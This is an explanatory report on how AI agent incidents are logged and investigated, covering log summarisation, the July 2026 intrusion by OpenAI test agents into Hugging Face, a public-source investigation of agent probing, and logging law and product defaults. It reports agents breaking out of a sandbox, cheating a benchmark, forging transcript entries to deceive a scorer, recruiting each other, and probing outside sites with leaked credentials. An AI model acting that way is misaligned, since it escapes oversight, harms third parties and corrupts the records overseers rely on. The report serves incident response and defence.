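Many tools shorten a log before a model reads it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes several approaches. Some tools summarise a run at different levels, from the overall plan down to single operations. Others extract the passages that seem relevant and pass only those to the model that makes the judgment. Others first choose a likely type of failure and then search the log for it. Tools that turn a log into a graph show clearly how steps depend on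 each other, but often reduce messages and arguments to notes or summaries.

Shortening the log can help a great deal. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, filtering the log raised GPT-5's accuracy at finding the decisive step by 13.6 percentage points. But Wang, Sun and colleagues warn that if a tool removes the decisive passage too early, later analysis can't recover it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the payroll file to a colleague, J. Moreno. The full log entry has these arguments:

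- to: j.moreno@northfield.example
- bcc: j.moreno@northfie1d.example
- attachment: payroll.xlsx

The second address has the digit 1 in place of the letter l and belongs to an attacker. A summary might read, "The agent emailed the payroll file to J. Moreno, as requested." That sentence is accurate but incomplete because it omits the address, and most readers would not look further.

A run without the blind copy could produce the same summary. Any test that uses only the summary must then flag both runs or neither, however good the model is. With the full entry, the investigator can compare both addresses with the user's contacts. *DriftNet* (2026), which describes a detector for prompt injection, similarly notes that whether forwarding a document is theft can depend on whether the recipient is a known contact, which the log of the step alone may not show.

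An operator can avoid this loss by keeping the original log and using the summary as an index to it. Some of the surveyed tools link each part of their output to the original entries. Copying addresses, file names, hosts and commands into the summary by a fixed rule would also help, because the model couldn't then leave them out.

However, showing a model every detail won't prevent most errors. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) examined why models misjudged agent runs in two tests. With GLM-5.2 as the judge, missing content explained 10% to 24% of the errors. In 69% to 81%, the model had the necessary evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

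### ANCHOR: language models reading system-level records

System-level records are much longer than action logs and harder for a person to read. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can investigate them. Its system, ANCHOR, turns audit records into a provenance graph and works in three stages.

1. A detector trained on normal activity examines the graph in 15-minute windows. It looks for events that are unusual for their type, since starting a program is naturally rarer than reading a file. It links windows that share the same rare behaviour.
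2. A language model reads the suspicious windows one process at a time. For each process, it receives a description of what is normal on that system and the evidence it has already confirmed.
3. The model writes an account of the attack, arranged by stages such as the initial break-in and the theft of data.

The researchers used six public datasets from DARPA exercises, in which experts attacked computers that were also doing ordinary work. They counted how many known indicators of compromise ANCHOR's account included and how many it assigned to the right stage of the attack.

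| Dataset | Operating system | Indicators recovered | Right stage | Attack windows selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3-CADETS | FreeBSD | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 4 of 4 |
| E5-CADETS | FreeBSD | 13 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 12 of 12 |
| E3-THEIA | Linux | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 7 of 10 |
| E5-THEIA | Linux | 10 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 2 of 2 |
| E3-ClearScope | Android | 3 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 5 of 5 |
| E5-ClearScope | Android | 7 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

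ANCHOR recovered 54 of the 84 indicators (64%) but placed only 31 (37%) in the right stage of the attack. It did poorly on Android even though the detector had selected every attack window, so it missed indicators while reading those windows. Zheng, He and colleagues attribute this to short-lived app files and to normal records with little useful description.

Giving the model a description of normal activity made the largest difference. On E3-CADETS, ANCHOR's model recovered 7 of the 16 indicators from the selected records alone and 14 with the added context. An earlier system, OCR-APT, also used a language model to write reports but had no such description, and it interpreted routine tools that list open files or memory use as signs of an attacker exploring the machine.

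Reading a full day of records with ANCHOR and the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.67 for E3-CADETS (4.5 million tokens) and $1.31 for E3-THEIA (8.8 million tokens). OCR-APT cost less than a cent per day with the same model but recovered only 7 of 16 indicators in E3-CADETS and 5 of 7 in E3-THEIA. At ANCHOR's prices, investigating one such set of records daily for a year would cost roughly $245 to $480. That excludes the detector, which needs its own hardware and a period of trustworthy normal activity to learn from.

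Neither measure counts harmless activity that ANCHOR's reports wrongly describe as part of an attack, so the study can't show how much checking a person would still have to do. The official accounts of these attacks have also been public for years, so the models may have been trained on them. The study also assumes that nobody manipulates the language model. This is risky for agent incidents, because the log may contain the text that misled the first model, and that text could also mislead the model investigating the incident.

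### Whether cheap reading justifies keeping finer traces

The time people needed to read detailed logs used to be a strong argument for coarse ones. At AgentRx's prices, a model can read 10,000 action logs for about $500, or $1,800 with the rule checks. People would need almost 3,700 hours, at 22 minutes per log. Reading only selected actions lowers the model's cost further. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, this used about a third of the tokens and caught 72.8% of unsafe runs, compared with 81.5% when the model read every action.

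Using a model to read logs inexpensively doesn't remove the base-rate problem, because a person still has to check the false alarms. A finer trace also gives the model more text to search, which makes the decisive step easier to miss. It is probably better to consult fine traces selectively. A model could first use the action log to identify the likely decisive step, and the investigator could then open the system-level records for that step and the three on either side. In a 40-step run, that means examining at most seven steps in detail. Based on the Who&When results, the investigator would have to widen the search in about 30% of cases, and perhaps more often in an attack. Wang, Sun and colleagues likewise conclude that finer analysis isn't always better and that the right depth depends on the question.

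The strongest reason to keep more detail is that an operator may be able to learn more from a detailed trace later, but no future model can read an argument that wasn't recorded. In 2025, the best method found about 14% of the decisive steps in the Who&When logs. In 2026, DeFA found 52.7% in the same logs. The two averages weight the groups of logs differently, but most of the gain must come from better models and methods, because the logs hadn't changed.

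Better ways to read a log don't reduce the slowdown from recording, the storage required or the sensitivity of the data. An investigator who sent Rain's recording of the stolen-key run to a model provider, for example, would disclose the private key a second time.

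## Two investigations of OpenAI agents in 2026

Most of the logs in these tests came from staged attacks or ordinary failures, but two investigations in 2026 dealt with real incidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Investigators of that intrusion had commands, server logs, messages between agents, and the models' written reasoning. In late September, the security company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours investigating other activity attributed to OpenAI agents, using only what anyone could find on the web.

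The agents in the July incident were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

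### How Hugging Face recovered the actions

Hugging Face's most useful record was some of the agents' own logs, which its responders retrieved from a machine at another company while they were stopping the intrusion. The agents had taken over that machine and used it as a base for the whole campaign. The responders matched the logged actions to shell commands and benchmark submissions, and then to their own platform's logs. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives the technical timeline, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the summary.

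The agents' log can show that an agent sent a command, and a matching entry in the platform's logs can show that it arrived. More than a quarter of the recovered actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, so the company's own logs probably contained little about those actions. Few victims will obtain an attacker's logs, and Hugging Face recovered only part of them.

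The accompanying replay, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, reports 17,613 actions. Hugging Face grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, averaging just under three actions each, and into nine phases.

Reading the actions was difficult because the agents had split, compressed and encrypted much of their traffic. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets the agents had handled. The investigators recovered the other three quarters after reproducing the encryption key. They could do so because the logs included the full contents of each message, not just a description.

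Hugging Face used language models to read most of the logs. According to its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its analysis agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the affected credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models had refused the task because the logs were full of attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company.

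### What the clusters and single commands answered

Grouping the actions made the course of the intrusion readable. The daily counts below come from noze.

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up the outside base and a way to send commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and source code |
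| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

About 44% of the actions took place on 11 July, a Saturday. This table is detailed enough for a manager to explain the incident to a board of directors, but not for an engineer to decide which passwords to change.

Hugging Face needed single commands to identify which accounts to shut down and which servers to check. At 22:43 on 11 July, for example, the agents used a stolen credential to get administrator access to several groups of internal servers. The credential belonged to a shared account that someone had mistakenly given full administrator rights. In the table, this is one of 7,677 actions in a day of "spreading", but the command itself identifies the account and the servers.

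OpenAI describes a narrower use of what seems to be the same credential, reporting that the agents used it to list about 54 destinations and obtain a read-only inventory of one server group. The two descriptions can both be right, because the agents may not have done everything the account's rights allowed. The commands an intruder ran are evidence of how much of that access was used. Without them, an investigator would have to assume that every server the account could reach was compromised.

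Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. The agents had also read an internal database. According to noze, Hugging Face used its network flow logs, which record how much data moves between machines, to rule out bulk copying of that database. The byte counts in the Stegano scenario provided the same kind of limit. Such a limit is little help in ruling out the copying of small amounts of data, and the agents did read some operational records about search queries.

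What investigators can learn about changes to source code depends on whether the record covers events or only their final result. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, although an agent had opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code). OpenAI adds that on 13 July the agents modified a private repository and started its automated checks, which ran one of the agents' commands. The pull request was later closed without being merged, and its branch was deleted. The two accounts are consistent if the review examined the repositories as they stood afterwards. An investigator who had only that final state might conclude that the agents had never changed anything.

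OpenAI's report also lists damage that is hard to see in a phase-by-phase summary. The agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

### How the two companies found they had the same incident

On 16 July, Hugging Face could tell that an automated agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used, or whether that model was open or a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

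Simple indicators connected the two investigations. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and preserved files that agents had left in an account at an outside storage service. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

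Credentials, server names and account names would rank low in the Pyramid of Pain, but they work well for linking two existing sets of records. A shared credential alone could be a coincidence, because the agents had found some Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the web, where another attacker could also have found them. The server name and storage account made coincidence much less likely.

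Both companies had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were leaving each other messages in a shared software store and using the store to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, another alert exposed a takeover of the store, and OpenAI replaced the store and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't realised how significant the messages were. At Hugging Face, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but noze reports that nobody had combined the signals or raised their priority in time. In terms of the earlier formula, the evidence was visible, recorded and kept, but the staff didn't recognise it. More detailed logs would probably not have helped either company at that point.

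### What the transcripts added about cause and intent

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' transcripts. Two worked at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full written reasoning. They also had about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which held roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files split into fragments.

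The transcripts most clearly changed the conclusion about motive. Hugging Face inferred from the commands and the datasets accessed that the goal was to steal the benchmark's solutions. This was reasonable, and the agents were indeed trying to cheat. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the "flag", the secret string that proves a task is solved, for any of their tasks. The agents believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find other runs of the benchmark and learn how this scorer worked.

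The belief was false. OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag. Much of the attack therefore resulted from a mistake about the scoring, which would have been very hard to discover from Hugging Face's logs. Taking five datasets of benchmark material is consistent with either motive.

Wijk and colleagues also traced the choice of target to about 08:00 UTC on 9 July, when the agent that had started the message board noticed a restricted dataset of benchmark runs on Hugging Face and asked the other agents for credentials. Another agent found working credentials the next day and posted them. On 11 July, one agent found a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more then joined in.

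The cause went back to the tasks themselves. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these impossible tasks.

Commands can be particularly misleading about intent, because an agent can issue careful commands while knowing that it shouldn't be in a system. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. Fortune added that the models may not have considered their work cheating. In the transcripts, however, agents discussed cheating openly. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they thought it would help the other agents.

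The transcripts also showed that, although Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing with some safeguards off. At about 01:30 on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face could see activity fall from 7,677 actions to 3,892 and then 1,130, but that could equally have meant that the attacker had found what it wanted or was trying to attract less attention.

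These agents don't fit neatly into either category of harmful agent. They weren't misused, since nobody at OpenAI had wanted them to attack Hugging Face, and no outsider had subverted them by planting instructions. Many did act on inserted text, but it came from other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. One OpenAI researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which may explain why they took such requests seriously. An investigator who read only one of the nine transcripts would find an instruction but would need other agents' transcripts to trace its origin.

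### Gaps and forgeries in the transcripts

Some transcripts were partly false because the agents, trying to mislead a scorer they imagined, developed ways to make the log record one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that prints REAL, but the recorded output was SPOOFTEST.

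All the forgeries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out better ones. In the REAL example, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the forgery had worked, so the model-level trace exposed a false entry in the action log. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even though anyone with the full transcript could read it. This helped the investigation, but future investigations can't rely on it. For actions that reached Hugging Face, the company's own logs are a better check, because the software that the agents had altered didn't write them.

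The transcripts were also incomplete. To measure the gaps, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Most of those agents' transcripts were missing a little, partly because the agents' containers had been reset, so the investigators estimated that they had records of slightly more than 90% of the activity. Other investigators could use the same simple method of checking one record against another to measure what is missing.

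OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for indicators of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that helped prepare the intrusion but did not take part in it. OpenAI later added 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from agents that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues substantially expanded and revised their findings as the data improved.

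The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, giving only approximate start and end times. The order of events within one transcript was clear, but the investigators also had to know which of the hundreds of agents had acted first. They reconstructed approximate times using a method they describe as reasonably well validated. Hugging Face had times to the minute but lacked the reasons for the actions, which the outside investigators had.

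The investigators couldn't experiment on the main model either. OpenAI had stopped running it on 25 July, and they were told that OpenAI's own researchers had no access. So nobody could query it repeatedly to test whether another agent's request had led it to join the attack. The best remaining evidence of why the agents acted is the model's written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

Reading the records was expensive and not very reliable. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. That is roughly $300 per transcript, though the credits also covered the message board and repeated analyses. By comparison, reading a short log costs about five cents at AgentRx's prices.

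Analysis agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages. Some of their errors went unnoticed for some time. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made that agent's conduct look better than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no person could have read this much in six days.

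OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cases they point out. One of those cases concerned how the main model had been trained. The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, which is the most basic question about its cause.

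The companies also revised their own reports. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. OpenAI also clarified that its next model, Astra, hadn't been involved, and that incidents involving UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, and the testing company Irregular were separate. The article argues that such corrections are a problem only when a company makes them silently. Reports on this incident may differ because they were written at different times, so it helps to check their dates before treating a difference as a contradiction.

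### Public traces of the same attack

Part of the July attack had been publicly visible all along. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, describes how researchers found a chain of web links in which agents had stored fragments of their code. In two weeks, the researchers followed many more chains and decoded over 80,000 scripts and other payloads. Some payloads were encrypted with keys stored in other chains, so they could have been unreadable to anyone with only a partial copy of the links.

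Hugging Face confirmed the payloads matched its own findings. It hadn't known about this list of links, but said it already had the same payloads from other sources. Outsiders had therefore found the same material by a different route, which supports Hugging Face's reconstruction. It also means the links, which contained credentials, had remained public for more than two months.

The 80,000 payloads can't be compared directly with Hugging Face's 17,600 actions or the 63,000 messages on the board, because each figure counts a different kind of event. The payloads are evidence of what agents tried to run, and some attempts will have failed. The evidence of intent is weaker still. Swarm traces reports that one agent called the server resources and credentials it had found "LOOT", which is suggestive, but the transcripts are much better evidence of what the agents thought they were doing.

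### Asymmetric Security's 48 hours

Reports had attributed a series of suspicious web requests, some aimed at the Australian government, to OpenAI agents. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) looked for further evidence of this activity between March and September. Asymmetric Security had neither the developer's transcripts nor a victim's logs.

The investigators relied on fragments that other people's services had happened to keep. One source was a public scanning service that opens web links and publishes a report on what happened. Another was a Portuguese web archive that had saved some of the agents' requests. A third was a wiki page from June on which an agent had asked for Australian prescription data. An administrator had deleted the page, but a copy survived elsewhere.

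The most definite finding concerned staging sites, where a website's owner tests changes before publishing them. Agents had reached the staging site of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Majid and colleagues found similar activity aimed at staging sites for Data USA, the health research institute IHME and the UN trade body UNCTAD. Some requests returned data, all of it public as far as the team knew.

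In the Australian case, a scan report had preserved the agent's program, which downloaded a spreadsheet of monthly prescriptions, selected certain rows, averaged 12 values in each and displayed the results in the title of a web page. The team could therefore identify the file and establish that it was public. This one entry helped the Australian agency in the same way that single commands helped Hugging Face. If the record had shown only that an agent contacted the staging site, the owner would not have known what it took.

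For other sites, the team could establish only attempts. It found probing of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic, among others. Agents also asked a climate data site for configuration files and a backup copy of a server program, neither of which is meant for visitors, but the team found no evidence that these requests succeeded. On 17 June, requests to a US Department of Education database included a condition that is always true. This could have made a badly protected database return more rows than it should, but the team couldn't confirm that this happened.

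Majid and colleagues say that some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible, so public information alone couldn't rule out access to sensitive data. The surviving records aren't a fair sample from which to judge this. They cover only requests that passed through a service that publishes or archives them, and the missing requests may have been quite different. Hugging Face had a record of the traffic, so it could set an upper limit on how much was copied from its database. Asymmetric Security had no such total for any of the sites. Even for the Australian program, which sent its results in pieces to another web service, confirming exactly what arrived would probably require that service's logs.

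The team's account of the cause is also an inference. The agents had searched for health, trade and university statistics, which suggests that someone had given them research tasks, possibly as part of an evaluation. When they had trouble retrieving the data, they turned to outside services. This account is plausible, but so was Hugging Face's explanation of the intrusion it suffered, and the transcripts showed that explanation was wrong about the main motive.

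### The two investigations compared

| Question | Hugging Face intrusion | Activity studied by Asymmetric Security |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a compromise? | Yes. The victim's logs, the agents' logs and the transcripts agree. | Agents reached staging sites and probed others. No theft of private data confirmed. |
| What caused it? | Often impossible tasks, a false belief about the scorer, and requests from other agents. The role of training is unresolved. | Probably research tasks that the agents struggled to complete. Inferred from their requests. |
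| What did it affect? | Named servers and credentials, five customer datasets and four code repositories. Small losses are harder to exclude. | One public file identified in detail. Access to sensitive data can't be ruled out. |

The public records were most useful for the first question and least useful for the third. More work might have turned up more fragments, as Swarm traces did by spending two weeks on links, but fragments can only add to the list of things that agents accessed. To show that the agents accessed nothing else, an investigator needs a record known to be complete for some period or system.

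The July investigators could check one party's records against another's, while Asymmetric Security usually had only one trace of each event. The level of detail alone doesn't explain the difference between the two cases, because the scan report of the Australian program was as detailed as most of Hugging Face's commands.

OpenAI could probably explain much of the activity that Asymmetric Security found, if it has kept its transcripts. OpenAI's technical report includes a similar case from a training run on 13 May, in which an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. The agent searched the web and then tried Hugging Face, because it reasoned that the exercise might have come from there. It used a login token that a Hugging Face user had accidentally made public. From outside, this would have looked like someone using a stolen token to search for a file. OpenAI could explain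 why the agent did this because it had the task and the agent's reasoning.

Those transcripts might still not show for certain what a website returned, particularly if the agent received the answer through another service. The websites' own access logs would be a better source, but their owners would need logs going back to March to cover the earliest activity.

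## What laws, standards and default settings preserve

Whether the owners of those websites still have logs from March depends on the law, their contracts with suppliers and default settings. The same is true of organizations that run AI agents. Few of these organizations are currently required by law to keep detailed agent logs, so an investigator will often find only what the software saved by default.

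### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. The classification depends on what a system is for, so being an agent doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applications would normally be high-risk, but the coding agent in the stolen-key example would not be, because checking a bibliography is on neither list.

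Three articles set out the duties.

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, to monitor it after sale, and to monitor its operation.
- **Article 19** requires providers, who develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
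- **Article 26** places the same minimum on deployers, the organizations that use the systems.

The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so it can be longer than six months. Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change it.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for these systems. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all three logging articles. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for Annex I products.

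The duty to report serious incidents, in Article 73, still applies from 2 August 2026. As written, the Act therefore requires providers of Annex III systems to report incidents for 16 months before it requires them to keep the logs that would explain them. The practical effect is uncertain, because the rules that define a high-risk system are also delayed.

### Missing fields and slow compromises

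Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts from universities and industry about what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They criticize the three articles for not specifying which fields to log for tool calls, memory writes or delegation (one agent or person handing a task to another). The Act specifies fields for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, whose logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

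Without a similar list for agents, a provider has to judge how much detail is enough. It might record that an agent used its email tool but not who it emailed. In the payroll example, that entry would be even less useful than the summary that left out the attacker's address.

The experts' own list is much longer. It includes:

- the full text available to the model at each point, and the model's written reasoning;
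- reads and writes to the agent's memory, with a complete copy of any memory that the agent can change;
- the origin of outside data;
- the tools the agent could use and the ones it did use;
- the identity and permissions behind each tool call, and who first requested the action;
- messages between agents, and the protocols they used.

It is easy to overlook whose identity an agent acts under. The agent may use a user's permissions or its own account, and an investigator who can't tell which won't know whose access to revoke. The list is based on expert judgment, and nobody has tested how much each item improves an investigation. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which items should be mandatory and how much time before and after an incident the log should cover.

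They also object that six months may be too short for a compromise that an attacker builds gradually. Suppose an attacker gets an agent to save a harmless-looking note in its memory in January, adds a second in March, and relies on both in October to redirect a payment. An operator who deletes logs after six months would still have the payment and the notes, but no log of the web page or message that led the agent to save those notes.

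Keeping all logs for longer is an expensive way to solve this. The operator could instead keep the record of each memory write, including its source, for as long as the memory is in use and for some time afterwards. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended the same approach for signing keys after the Storm-0558 intrusion.

### US guidance on rogue agents

The closest US equivalent is a voluntary document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by NIST (the US standards institute), the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI, and the document's definition of an "SI agent" would cover an ordinary AI agent. Townsend (2026) uses the more familiar term "AI agents" for the same subject in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

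The document is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. The fifth of its ten practices is to collect, retain and analyze evidence. Some of its preparatory measures would also produce useful records. For example, it advises operators to send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, which could record each destination outside the agent's own machine. It also advises them to define indicators and severity scores for incidents in advance.

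The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that the operator discards after a task. This limits what an agent can leave behind for later runs, but it could destroy evidence unless the operator copies the records out first, as AgentSpy does.

The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed it to take. NIST, NSA and CISA treat actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed, so neither can be the primary cause of a control incident. The theft in the stolen-key example would therefore not meet the definition. The July attack on Hugging Face probably would, since the messages that recruited agents came from other agents and not from an outside attacker.

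An operator needs a model-level trace to apply this distinction, since system calls don't show whether anyone instructed the agent.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's playbook leaves victims exposed. The playbook includes practices for coordinating with affected parties and receiving reports from outsiders, but it is voluntary, so it gives victims no right to see the operator's transcripts. In July, those transcripts held the best evidence of why the agents attacked.

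Prosecutors may give companies a stronger incentive to keep records. In a memo of 3 December 2026, the US attorney general told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did and of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around it. Robinson (2026) explains in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the memo creates no new legal obligation and requires no particular way of keeping records. But a company that can't reconstruct an incident may find it harder to show prosecutors that it took compliance seriously.

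US federal civilian agencies must meet the logging requirements in M-26-14, a memorandum from the White House budget office. In August 2026, CISA published a reference architecture to help them comply. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, the architecture includes a self-assessment that checks whether logs are usable, timely and detailed enough in practice. This is a better test than checking whether logging is switched on.

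### OpenTelemetry leaves out the conversation by default

Developers who want to log an agent in a standard format often use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names and structures for monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI represent each model call as a span, a timed record of one operation, and use other spans for the agent's steps. A monitoring system can then display runs from different products in the same way.

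OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* are both still in "Development" status, so their field names can change. The Partnership on AI, the software company Splunk and the research centre CSET all described logging standards as underdeveloped in filings to NIST in March 2026, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

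The more serious problem for investigators is that the event that holds the chat history is opt-in under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*. The required field is the name of the operation, such as "chat", with an error type if the operation failed and a conversation identifier if there is one. Part of the reason, according to an older version of the conventions, is that prompts and replies can be sensitive and long, and sending large amounts of data to a monitoring system can slow the application.

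Developers can easily overlook the option. With OpenAI's Python library, one line of code starts the logging, but the developer has to turn on recording of prompts and replies separately, as Greptime (2026), a database company, points out. The late-2025 versions of the conventions also made the arguments and results of tool calls optional. With those defaults, a log of the stolen-key run would contain less than an ordinary action log. It could show that the agent had used its shell tool and how long the call took, but not that it had run sync_cache.sh.

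These choices suit engineers, the main users of such data. An engineer who wants to know why an application is slow needs times, error types and token counts, and has no reason to read customers' conversations.

### What common products keep

Products differ in how much they save, where they save it and for how long. The table covers three agents, as well as OpenTelemetry and OpenAI's API, which other companies' agents can use to access OpenAI's models. The entries for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are based on its documentation from late 2025.

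| Product | Recorded by default | Must be switched on | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Transcripts; assembled prompts; tool calls and results, with long text shortened | Nothing further for these records | 14 days for recorded prompts, and about 10 megabytes per session |
| Claude Code | Transcripts on the user's computer | Export to a monitoring system; the text of prompts in that export | 30 days for transcripts; the operator's choice for exports |
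| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Audit entries with the user, time and files accessed; conversation text stored separately | Longer retention of audit entries | 180 days for standard audit entries |
| OpenTelemetry | Operation, errors and timing | Prompts, replies and chat history | The operator's choice |
| OpenAI's programming interface | The provider's copy of prompts and replies | Storage of the operator's own copy | 30 days, or none under a zero-retention contract |

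The OpenAI figures come from Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a security blog post. The provider's copy is an unreliable backup for an operator because OpenAI keeps it mainly to check for abuse, and the 30 days may pass before anyone notices an incident.

Local transcripts include the conversation, but the user or a malicious script can usually alter them. Exporting events to another machine prevents this, but if the operator leaves prompt text out of the export, the protected copy lacks evidence of what led the agent to act.

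None of these defaults provides a system-level trace. An operator who wants one has to install a separate recorder, such as AgentSpy or AgentSight, before an incident.

### File accesses missing from Copilot's log

Even a correctly enabled log can have gaps. Microsoft 365 Copilot can search and summarize an organization's documents, and its audit entries normally identify the files it used. In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported that Copilot could sometimes give a user information from a file without leaving an audit entry for that file.

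Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers that month, so customers didn't have to install anything. According to Korman, the company didn't plan to notify customers. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had described the same fault a year earlier, so it may have affected logs for a long time.

The fix can't restore the missing entries, so an investigator looking into a leak from before the fix can't treat the absence of a Copilot entry as proof that an employee didn't get a file's contents through Copilot. Investigators can look for the 24-hour pauses in MailItemsAccessed, but nothing in the audit log would have pointed to the missing Copilot entries. An organization that never heard about the fault could still draw the wrong conclusion from its old logs.

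Other records may supply the missing information. If the organization has kept the text of the conversation, Copilot's reply may contain material that could only have come from the file. Without that text, the investigator has to consider every file the user could reach through Copilot.

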